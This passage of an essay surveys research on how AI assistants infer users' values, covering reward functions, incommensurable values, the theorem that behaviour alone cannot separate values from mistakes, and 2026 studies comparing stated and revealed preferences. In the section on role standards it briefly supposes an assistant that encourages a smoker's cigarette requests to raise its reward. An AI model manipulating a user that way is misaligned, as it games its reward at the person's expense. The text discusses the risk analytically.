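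Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages, so that the model includes the person's reasons. The person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, such as health, kindness to animals and taste. They then weigh these evaluations against one another, as far as they can, to rank the options in a way that suits the situation. Finally, they choose what to do. Preferences form only at the second stage, from the person's values.

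A defender of reward functions could include health, kindness and taste as separate inputs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much to like in this, but object that the function would still not record why the person made a particular trade-off. They also argue that a value such as helpfulness is not a simple feature of an action, since judging whether an action helped someone means working out what that person was trying to do. This second objection is less persuasive, because a program could work that out and pass the result to the reward function.

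Their second premise is that some values have no common scale. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say that either is better, which is not the same as finding them equally good. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 for staying would make staying the better option, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function cannot represent this because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

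One argument for closing such gaps is that they leave people open to exploitation. Someone who plans to stay might agree to leave instead, since neither option is better. They might then swap leaving for staying with £100 less, for the same reason. They have now lost £100 and gained nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by other philosophers, reply that people can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. The person gave up staying with the full sum, so they would refuse the second swap. An assistant could follow the same rule, although the rule does not settle what it should do when it first meets a gap.

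*The Specification Trap* argues that an assistant that keeps several values separate still has to choose one action at a time. It must therefore weigh the values after all, pick arbitrarily or ask the person, and it cannot ask about everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that people willingly trade values off in everyday matters such as groceries and travel plans, and are happy for an assistant to use a reward function there. The assistant can then save its questions for choices like emigration, which people would expect to make themselves. The smoker's cigarettes are harder to classify, because buying them is both an everyday purchase and part of a struggle over how to live.

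The third premise concerns *expected utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice, on which the rational action is the one with the highest average utility. The theory covers how to pursue preferences and requires them to be consistent, but it provides no standard for judging which ones are worth having. A person who consistently wants to smoke and one who consistently wants to quit are equally rational under the theory.

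A common fix is for the assistant to aim for what the person would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps when people change their minds because they have learned something. They argue that it fails when someone's preferences have adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment, because the new preferences need not be better informed than the old ones. In such cases, the assistant needs a standard that does not come from the preferences themselves.

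### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant should meet the standards of its social role, as people expect a good nurse or secretary to do. They suggest that a good assistant would not assume it knows for certain what a person wants, or carry a preference over from one setting to another without good reason. When the person faces a hard choice, it would help them understand the options and leave the decision to them. It would put the person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and leave room for those values to change. It would also refuse to help harm other people.

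They argue that developers already do something like this. People paid to rate a chatbot's replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than whether they would want it themselves. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, even though developers often call them preferences.

Role standards could also remove a bad incentive. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for how well it carries out each instruction and tries to maximise its total reward. It always succeeds when a smoker asks it to buy cigarettes, but often fails when the smoker asks for help quitting. Its total would be higher if the smoker kept asking for cigarettes, so it has a reason to encourage those requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building assistants that have no preference between receiving one instruction and another, though they say that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

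An assistant that knows the standard would still have to learn each user's preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. When the smoker asks for a packet on Monday, the assistant can put their values first only if it knows whether Sunday's resolution came from those values or from guilt that had passed by the next morning. The standard still helps while the assistant is unsure, because a good human assistant in that position might buy the one packet and mention the resolution, but would not set up a weekly delivery.

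Standards can also conflict. *The Specification Trap* points out that an instruction to be helpful and harmless describes a conflict without resolving it. Buying the packet is both helpful and harmful, and someone still has to decide which matters more in this case.

Someone must also choose the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to do this collectively, and that the standards should rest on agreement among the people they affect. Until such agreement exists, the companies that build assistants will make most of these choices. This revives the worry that led economists to defer to people's choices, because a company that defines good assistance can define it in a way that excludes its customers' objections. One advantage of a public standard over a private guess about what users really want is that people can read it and argue with it.

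### Recording values instead of rankings

An assistant that puts a person's values first needs some way to store them. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which include the reasons behind a value and its links to other values. Such a model could record that someone looks after their health to be there for their children. A preference ranking leaves out these reasons, so someone who puts work before friends gets the same ranking whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure.

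Edelman and colleagues also think that plain text is not enough to represent values, although developers now commonly write principles in ordinary language and leave a language model to interpret them. A sentence can express an addiction or a slogan as easily as a value, and its form does not distinguish them. They want representations that restrict what can count as a value, as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without dictating which values people hold. With such a representation, an assistant asked for help with health might establish that the user wants vitality and joy, not simply the longest possible life.

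An assistant that asks people about their preferences needs some idea of what values are like before it can choose its questions, because there are infinitely many pairs of options it could ask someone to compare. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, it would have to ask about something like keeping a promise under pressure, because a choice between two random products would reveal nothing about integrity.

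Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Their restriction on what counts as a value may also be difficult to apply. They would exclude addictions, which seems right for a smoker who wants to quit. But another smoker might say that a cigarette with old friends is one of the best parts of the week. The model's designer would have to decide how much of that statement to count as a value, since it reflects both an addiction and a friendship.

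Even an accurate account of someone's values can go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn that an assistant with an old picture of its user may hold the user to it. In their mathematical model, the assistant updates its picture by

new picture = (1 − λ) × old picture + λ × the user's current values

where λ sets how fast it learns. Suppose the smoker quits for good. With λ = 0.1, the old values still make up about 35% of the picture after ten updates, so the assistant may go on suggesting cigarettes to someone who has stopped wanting them. With λ = 0.5, they make up only 0.1%. But if the assistant judges current values partly by what the person does, a fast learner has the opposite problem. After three updates during a bad week, a single relapse would account for 87.5% of its picture of what this person cares about.

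## Whether observation can separate values from mistakes

An assistant that treats a relapse as a sign of what the smoker cares about mistakes a habit for a value. Its designer could prevent this by building in a model of cravings, but nobody can list every way people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an assistant cannot learn for itself which choices are mistakes, however long it watches people, unless it starts with some assumption about what counts as a mistake.

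### Three kinds of ambiguity

A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if enough of that data would single it out. Behaviour may fail to do so for three reasons.

Different numbers can express the same preferences. If we double every outcome's score, or add ten points to each, the ranking stays the same. This ambiguity is harmless because an assistant would make the same choices with either set of numbers.

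A person may also never have faced the choice that would reveal what they want. Someone who always takes crisps over fruit might like salt, or might like food that crunches. Offering them a choice between a soft salted pretzel and a crunchy unsalted cracker would help show which. If a person always chooses optimally, watching them in enough different environments removes this ambiguity.

The hardest ambiguity is between values and errors. Suppose someone eats crisps every evening when the bag is open on the table, but eats fruit when we put the bag in a cupboard. It seems natural to explain this by saying that they prefer fruit and the open bag tempts them, but their behaviour also fits someone who prefers crisps when the bag is open, prefers fruit when it is shut, and makes no mistake either time. Whatever we change next, we can extend both explanations to cover the result.

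### Why every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage. It already knows the person's whole policy, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. It only has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes four steps:

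1. Take the policy that the person follows.
2. Choose any reward function, however absurd. It might give a point for every stubbed toe.
3. Define a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always produces the policy from step 1.
4. Give this planner the reward function from step 2. It produces exactly what the person does.

Step 2 allowed any reward function, so the person's behaviour cannot rule any out. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that we cannot infer what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

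An assistant with no further premise can do little better than guess. Suppose it must serve crisps or fruit, and the person gains 1 point from the snack they like and loses 1 from the other. If it always serves crisps, it falls 2 points short of the best choice whenever the person likes fruit. If it tosses a coin, it falls 1 point short on average whatever the person likes, and no other rule has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which says that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

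*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for records of any length. Two people could leave identical records even though one would be better off with crisps and the other with fruit. An assistant that sees only the record has the same chance of choosing crisps for both people, and the same chance of choosing fruit. These two chances add up to at most 1, so they cannot both be above one half, and the assistant will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the two people. A longer record of the same kind would not help. The assistant could do better with a reliable statement from the person, an experiment to which the two people would respond differently, or a justified restriction on what people might want.

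### Four explanations of the same habit

A planner that ignores its input is a strange account of a human being, but other strange accounts also fit the behaviour. Here are four explanations of why someone takes crisps from an open bag every evening. Three of them, the maximiser, the minimiser and the creature of habit, come from Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions.

| | Score for crisps | Score for fruit | How the person chooses |
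|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest score |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest score |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes crisps, whatever the scores |
| Tempted fruit-lover | 0 | 1 | Adds 2 points to crisps because the bag is open, then takes the highest score |

All four explanations predict the same snack, but the right help differs for each. An assistant should buy more crisps for the maximiser and throw them out for the minimiser. The creature of habit is equally well off whatever the assistant does. The tempted fruit-lover would like the bag moved.

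The minimiser is the most troubling of these because we can make one from any sensible explanation by reversing the sign of every score and supposing that the person seeks the lowest score instead of the highest. Whatever values an assistant infers, the opposite values therefore explain the behaviour equally well.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule does not eliminate the minimiser, even though a person who unerringly makes themselves miserable sounds contrived.

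Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits contains the person's policy, which one short instruction can extract by running the planner on the reward function. A second short instruction, "do this, whatever the scores", turns that policy into the creature of habit. The maximiser and the minimiser take only slightly more. The creature of habit is therefore always close to the simplest explanation. If the simplest explanation takes 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100, the creature of habit takes at most 10,100.

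A sensible explanation probably needs more information, because it has to include how large each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what each person would pay, but not how much of that price is a mistake. People also disagree about how to explain behaviour and what counts as rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who faced a well-known puzzle about gambles disagreed about which answer was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are nearly as simple as any other, but the claim that a sensible explanation needs more information is a conjecture.

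The proof depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct explanation of a person is the one-character program "0" and every rival takes millions of characters. Applying Occam's razor in that language would give the right answer. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same explanation differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the languages, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as running a planner or reversing a sign have short programs. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify.

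The choice of language can matter even among reasonable ones. Under a common version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the explanations based on a person's values and on their mirror image differ by only 10 bits, the shorter is favoured by about 1,000 to 1. The proof limits the size of this difference but doesn't determine which explanation is shorter. A designer would have to know already which one is right to pick a language that favours it, so the choice of language would be an implicit assumption about values.

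Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones still leaves the strange explanations ranked near the top. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But it would still allow an explanation in which the person acts from habit in half of all situations and maximises reward in the other half.

### How accurate the assumptions have to be

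Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premise a *normative assumption*, because it concerns which behaviour counts as a mistake and observation alone cannot supply it. Every IRL method contains one. The Boltzmann rule, for example, assumes that whatever a person does most often in a situation is best for them. The problem would be manageable if such an assumption only had to be roughly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far a roughly right assumption is enough. They study *misspecification*, a mismatch between the observer's model of choice and how people really choose, and assume the observer has unlimited data.

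An observer who assumes that people choose optimally makes no allowance for mistakes. The Boltzmann model does, and it can still work with the wrong noise setting, α, because doubling α has the same effect as doubling every score. But Ghosal and colleagues' warning against setting α too high still applies when records are short or people's mistakes are systematic.

If an assistant only needs to know the best action in each situation, the Boltzmann model can handle many more kinds of mistakes. It works for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. This includes clumsy or distracted people, however their slips are distributed. It does not include a smoker who wants to quit but smokes on most days, so the model is not guaranteed to work for habits that people regret.

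Small errors about how a person weighs the future can also be serious. Suppose an observer thinks that someone counts tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's. Now imagine a reward function that adds 900 points for taking crisps and subtracts 1,000 the next day. At 90%, the two cancel out:

900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0

The observer therefore cannot tell from the person's behaviour whether their reward function includes this pair. If the true figure is 91%, the pair is worth 900 − 910 = −10 points. An assistant that inferred the pair and later planned with the correct figure would keep crisps away from someone who prefers having them by 1 point. Because the two amounts can be as large as we like, even a very small error in the discount rate can cause this problem.

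The same problem arises when the observer is wrong about the outcomes of actions. Suppose the observer thinks a mystery snack box is equally likely to contain crisps or fruit. Adding 1,000 points to the value of crisps and subtracting 1,000 from the value of fruit then leaves the observer's estimate of the box's average value unchanged. If the real chance of crisps is 51%, the same change raises the box's average value by 20 points.

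Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that even a tiny error about the discount rate, or about how actions change the world, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward function is within 0.5 of the true one, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated. This applies to all the standard models and probably to most new ones. A correct model of choice doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reward function learned in one environment may fail in another that works slightly differently. This weakens one of the main arguments for inferring reward functions instead of copying behaviour, that reward functions are easier to reuse.

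These are worst cases, though. A packet of crisps is not realistically worth 900 points to anyone, so an observer who considered only modest reward functions would avoid the most extreme errors in my example. Skalse and Abate find that much of their analysis still holds when the possible reward functions are restricted, but they describe these results as preliminary. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that an assistant with a slightly wrong model may do well in practice, but this is not guaranteed.

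### People whose plans reverse

An assistant might also want to work out what Alice, who gave in at the donut shop, would do without present bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that in almost any task with a limited number of steps, behaviour is not enough to determine this, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the bias. Rewards that cancel out for someone with present bias may not cancel out for someone without it, so two reward functions can lead to identical behaviour with the bias but different choices without it. The proof concerns one environment at a time, so observing the same person in other environments might narrow the possibilities.

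### Where inference goes wrong in practice

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe more everyday failures. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes they knew it was closed concludes that they wanted a walk. Someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and the observer concludes that they mean to keep resetting them. A platform sees a student reading course notes most days but never sees the exam or the job that follows, so its data don't include the purpose of the reading.

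Even deciding what counts as an action can require an assumption about values. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow reveals anything about what the pilot wants. Software that labels the blow as a choice relies on the assumption that it does.

Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is about procrastination. A person has nine days to write a paper, which will take one day of tedious work, and leaves it until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans applied two models to this record. The first assumed that people choose optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that the person did not care about the paper. When the person finally wrote it, the model attributed the whole record to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and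 never gave a high probability that the person didn't care. An assistant that used the first model might have cancelled the deadline reminders on day six.

Training a model to predict behaviour better may not prevent such errors. Imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal, but has a small error in how the person pursues it, could easily do worse. Yet the first model would fail as soon as a shortcut to the goal appeared. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the details of how people work to reveal their goal, but point out that in language modelling, simple models that ignored sentence structure had predicted words better than models built around it.

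Steinhardt and Evans's last example is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial or is convinced that he would start again. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in many hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think, based on what people know about addiction, that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. Becker and Murphy might say that he has weighed the harm and prefers to smoke, and no evidence about how he behaves, or would behave in other situations, could settle the dispute.

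### Trying to learn people's biases from data

Since some assumption is necessary, researchers have tried to find a weak one and learn the rest from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The researchers can adjust the network until its policies match a person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function.

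They assume throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That is not enough, because a perfect minimiser is also consistent. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- **Some known goals.** The researchers know what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns the person's biases from those tasks, and the researchers then use it to infer what the person wants in the others.
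- **Near-competence.** The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate perfect planners, and the researchers then adjust the network and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour.

The experiment used simulated people who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some had no systematic bias, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about their moves, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type came with and without random noise, making twelve in all. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

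| Method, using a neural network as the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the person follows the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Learn the biases, with some known goals | 90% |
| Learn the biases, assuming near-competence | 86% |
| Learn the biases, with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The method that made no further assumption inferred worthless goals but predicted behaviour best. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of the simulated person who made no errors, compared with 62–64% for the two methods that inferred goals well.

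In a podcast interview with Filan, Shah said that learning biases had helped only "a little bit", and that knowing people's goals added surprisingly little to the assumption that they were nearly competent. Neural networks were also imperfect planners. For the error-free person, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and a learned one about 87%, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning biases. Their own figures show that whether it does depends on the person. The exact planner, which included no systematic bias, scored 88% or more for every type of person without random noise, but below 10% for two of the noisy types.

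It is also unclear how well either assumption would apply to real people. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets so that their goals are known. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth twice as much as one. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so someone's mistakes with lottery tickets may reveal little about their mistakes with smoking. Assuming near-competence rules out the perfect minimiser, but it also counts against the explanation that a smoker wants to quit, because someone who wants to quit but gives in every day is not close to optimal. An assistant that relied on this assumption would lean towards the view that the smoker likes smoking.

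### What people already assume about one another

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions they did not get from observation. They find this encouraging because designers might be able to identify a small set of these assumptions and let an assistant learn the rest from data.

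A conversation between Filan and Shah illustrates one such assumption. Shah worried that an assistant would see someone eating cake and conclude that they didn't care about their health. Filan replied that the same person also wears a seatbelt, which is good evidence that they want to live. Shah answered that a system that assumes people choose perfectly could infer that they object to dying in a crash but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. Hardly anyone would take that explanation seriously, because we expect people's reasons for wanting to stay alive to apply to both causes of death.

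Evidence from a person's brain activity might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet. The player may want to win the money. Or the player may think, from the opponent's confident manner, that the opponent has better cards, and call in order to lose, hoping to seduce him. The call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. If we could see whether the player was thinking about the cards or about the opponent's manner, we could tell which goal the player had. But we would first have to work out which brain activity represented which thought, and that would require further assumptions.

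Language models may offer a shortcut, because the text they train on is full of human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. But there seems to be little or no direct testing of whether they have acquired usable normative assumptions from it. The nearest evidence is Liu and colleagues' finding that language models overestimate how rational people are, as human observers also do. This suggests that the models share at least one human assumption, though a misleading one. A proper test would give a model records of people's choices and check whether it could identify those that the people themselves, on reflection, regarded as mistakes. The test would have to include hard cases such as smoking, because agreement on obvious mistakes such as stubbing a toe proves little.

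Shah's own reply is that an assistant doesn't need to infer everything. In the interview, Shah expected an assistant to fail if it learned a reward function from behaviour and then optimised it perfectly. Shah preferred an assistant that works like a good employee. Asked to plan a city, it would read about urban planning, survey the future residents, explain its proposals and change them when its user objected. Watching people's behaviour would provide much less than a fifth of what it learned.

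For most everyday tasks, this answer is convincing. An assistant that orders the wrong bread can find out the next morning, without ever settling which of its customer's habits are errors. The smoker is harder to help because Sunday's correction conflicts with Monday's, so the assistant needs a normative assumption to choose between them. It could, for example, trust what the smoker says in a calm moment. This assumes much less than a complete theory of human error does, and the smoker can understand the assumption and decide whether to accept it.

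## Whether assistants learn more from what people do or from what they say

An assistant that trusts what the smoker says in a calm moment depends on the smoker being able to put their preferences into words. Language models make it easier to test whether assistants learn more from words or actions, because they can follow instructions in ordinary language and read a record of someone's choices. Researchers can give one copy of a model a person's words and another copy a record of the same person's actions and see which does better, though the result depends on how they measure performance.

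### Thirteen lotteries and a written instruction

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers had 267 people choose between two lotteries in each of 13 questions, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 similar questions. Participants could see their earlier choices while writing, and their bonus could depend on what the agent chose. They then answered the new questions themselves. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, the 13 earlier choices and another copy the written instructions, and counted how often each correctly predicted the new choices.

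| What the predictor had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices in two easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

The gap between 74% and 71% is small but statistically significant. Knowing a person's choices added nine percentage points over knowing nothing about them, and knowing their instructions added six. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions. In the easy questions, one lottery was plainly better, so the answers revealed little about the person.

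The difficulty seems to lie more in writing the instructions than in reading them. Claude's own instructions did nearly as well as the choices, and they averaged 1,546 characters, over six times the length of people's. But instructions written by a model don't always do this well, and GPT-5.4's predicted only 71% of choices.

Instructions worked worst for people whose choices did not follow a simple rule. Suppose one question offers $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40, and another offers a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40. The second question only divides both chances by four, so under expected utility theory anyone who prefers the $30 in the first should also prefer it in the second. But people often switch to the $40. Someone who switches may write "pick the option most likely to pay", which predicts their first choice but not their second. Ellis and Huang found no significant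 difference between choices and instructions among participants who showed no such reversals. Each additional reversal reduced accuracy by 4.1 points with instructions and by 2.6 with choices.

But a reversal might be a mistake. The experiment scores a prediction as correct if it matches what the person later chose, so a model that reproduces a reversal is scored as correct even when the reversal was a mistake. If the person would stand by their written rule and regard the switch as a slip, the instructions were the better guide to what they prefer on reflection, but the experiment scored them as wrong. The same scoring applied to the smoker would favour purchase records over "I'm trying to quit", because the records better predict the next purchase. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that present bias could make it unclear which preference to score against. Their result is good evidence for learning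 from choices that people seldom regret, but the experiment cannot detect regret.

People were also poor judges of which source would serve them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate source when asked whether an agent should use their choices or their instructions, which is not reliably better than chance. Always using the choices would have been right for about 62% of the same people.

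### "I value accuracy" and "keep it short"

A lottery has only prizes and probabilities, while a chatbot's reply has many features that a person may not think to mention. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied people's preferences among such replies using PRISM, a public dataset collected in 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety in a chatbot's replies. They then held about six conversations each. Every conversation began with up to four chatbots answering the same message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 of these replies.

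Whether people rewarded the qualities they said they cared about depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. They first used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content, or the number of cautionary phrases for safety. By this measure, stated priorities made no detectable difference on average. When they instead used other participants' opinions of how factual or safe each chatbot was, people who prioritised a quality gave higher scores to chatbots that others saw as strong in it. This effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

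So people's priorities do relate to what they like, but a program that counts numbers and names may not detect the connection. The second measure also has weaknesses. It describes a chatbot's general reputation rather than the particular reply, and chatbots with a good reputation for one quality tended to have one for all the others.

Length was the feature most strongly associated with high scores, and the survey had not asked about it. A typical increase in length went with 5.6 more points. Readers also tended to see longer replies as more factual, so someone who says they want accuracy may reward length. People who had specifically asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, even when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations. The software that searched for such comments missed roughly four in five of them, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, the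 result suggests that an assistant can learn more about how long its answers should be from a request such as "keep it short" than from a list of someone's values.

Neither words nor past scores helped much in predicting which of two replies a person would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. Adding a person's comments improved this by 0.13 percentage points. Adding their past liking for particular chatbots improved it by the same amount, but that gain could have been chance. Stated priorities brought no detectable improvement. A better model of people in general added 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues found that people did differ consistently in how much they liked long answers, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's taste. More data may not help much either. They cite a study in which 530 of the participants returned two years later,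 and training on an individual's own ratings brought only marginal gains.

For a new user, then, an assistant may do best to start from what most people like. As with the lotteries, these scores measure an immediate reaction, so they cannot show whether someone who enjoyed a long answer later thought it was worth the time.

### Describing a person from their screen

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that direct statements of preference are informative but rare, so agents often have to rely on behaviour. Software that watches a person's screen has far more behaviour to learn from than a few conversations would provide. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns this behaviour into sentences about the person, each with a confidence score.

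One model transcribes what is on the screen and what the person is doing. A filter then removes anything the person would probably not want recorded, such as a bank password. Next, a language model writes down what it infers about the person, with its reasoning, a confidence score from 1 to 10 and an estimate of how soon the inference will go out of date. Finally, the system looks up related inferences it made earlier and revises them in light of the new one.

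In one example, the system recorded that its user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and then that the user had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It gave each observation a confidence of 6. It then merged them into one statement, that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

The rise in confidence is reasonable, since the second observation supports the first. But the word "distracted" implies that the recipes are a lapse and the writing is what the user wants to be doing, which neither observation shows. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann proved observation cannot supply. The language model presumably learned it from how people write about one another. The researchers joke that they disagree about what an accurate user model would do for them. The advisers, who are productive,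 would benefit greatly from one, while the first author, who was the user in this example, thinks the "Real Them" would enjoy procrastinating.

Language models also tend to produce vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues reduced this problem in *PREDICT* by splitting each inferred preference into parts and checking the parts against several examples of the person's behaviour. Their method improved on earlier ones by 66% in a simple grid world and by 41% in a writing task.

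Shaikh and colleagues tested their system on the last 200 emails of each of 18 people, who judged 76% of its statements to be correct. All the statements with the highest confidence were correct. To check the confidence scores, the researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would give 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that could not look up related statements.

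Five people then let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of its statements to be correct, but its confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than always answering 50%. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements. This is safer than having too much confidence, but the confidence scores were not yet a good basis for deciding when to act. Many of the true statements were plain facts, such as where someone worked. The participants hesitated more over statements about their feelings or values, and one found them judgemental.

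### Deciding when to interrupt

Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant on top of this model that offers help without waiting for a request. It interrupts if

p × B − (1 − p) × F > −p × M

where p is the chance that the person will find the suggestion useful, B is the benefit if they do, F is the annoyance if they don't, and M is the loss from withholding a useful suggestion. If B is 5, F is 3 and M is 1, the assistant should speak up whenever p is above one third. A language model estimates all four numbers from what the system has inferred about the person, so a mistaken picture of the person can distort every part of the calculation.

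All five participants found at least one suggestion they were excited about. They rated a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent, and about a fifth as promising but badly carried out. One participant received a plan for moving house that took account of their budget, their room-mate and their worries about the move. Another watched video game streams, so the assistant worked out which game characters they liked and found more streamers who played them. The participant watched some of these. They may have wanted more streams, but the assistant would have made the same suggestion to someone trying to watch less. Shaikh and colleagues recognise this danger, and warn that an accurate model might help someone cancel meetings to make time for ice cream.

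In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) go further by letting the assistant learn from how people react to it. Their desktop agent, Coco, treats a suggestion as well timed if the person accepts it and badly timed if they dismiss it. With these signals alone, Coco could avoid dismissals by never offering anything, so it also looks back for moments when it stayed silent and the person then got stuck, repeated the same steps or asked for help. It uses all this to rewrite its own instructions about when to step in.

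The researchers first tested Coco on simulated users. A language model received a written description of each user and decided when that user would welcome help. The table gives F1 scores for one of the three models they tried. F1 combines how often the assistant offered help when it was needed with how often its offers were welcome, and a perfect score is 1.

| Simulated user | No personal information | Given the written description | After learning from reactions |
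|---|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Eager, hands-on | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Learning-oriented | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Reserved draft | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

As with the lotteries, examples worked better on average than a description, even though the same description determined the simulated user's reactions. But almost all of the gain came from the first two users. Learning from reactions brought no improvement for the learning-oriented user, who wanted help only when stuck, and the written description worked better for the "reserved draft" user. The rate of false alarms also rose, from about 5% with no personal information to 25% after learning. An assistant that learns this way may suit people who like a lot of help better than people who would rather be left alone.

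Ten people then used Coco for a week, and its F1 score rose from about 0.20 to 0.52. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers counted a missed opportunity only when someone asked for help, and people may have wanted help without asking. The rise is still good evidence that an assistant can learn when to offer help from people's reactions. But help that people accept isn't always good for them. If the smoker accepts an offer to reorder cigarettes, Coco's learning rule counts the offer as a success, and Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable patterns of behaviour.

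### Working out goals together

Screen activity can show what someone is doing without showing why. A person who compares house prices in another city and reads about its schools may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a community where they no longer feel they belong. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a system that combines a record of computer use with what the person says about it.

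Before Tempo starts watching, the person answers twelve questions on topics such as their roles, daily routine, sources of stress and recent changes in their life, without being asked to state their goals. Tempo then groups clicks and keystrokes into actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into long-term pursuits. The person can trace each pursuit back to the screenshots behind it and then reword it, remove it, merge it with another or move the evidence elsewhere. Later rounds of inference must be consistent with these edits.

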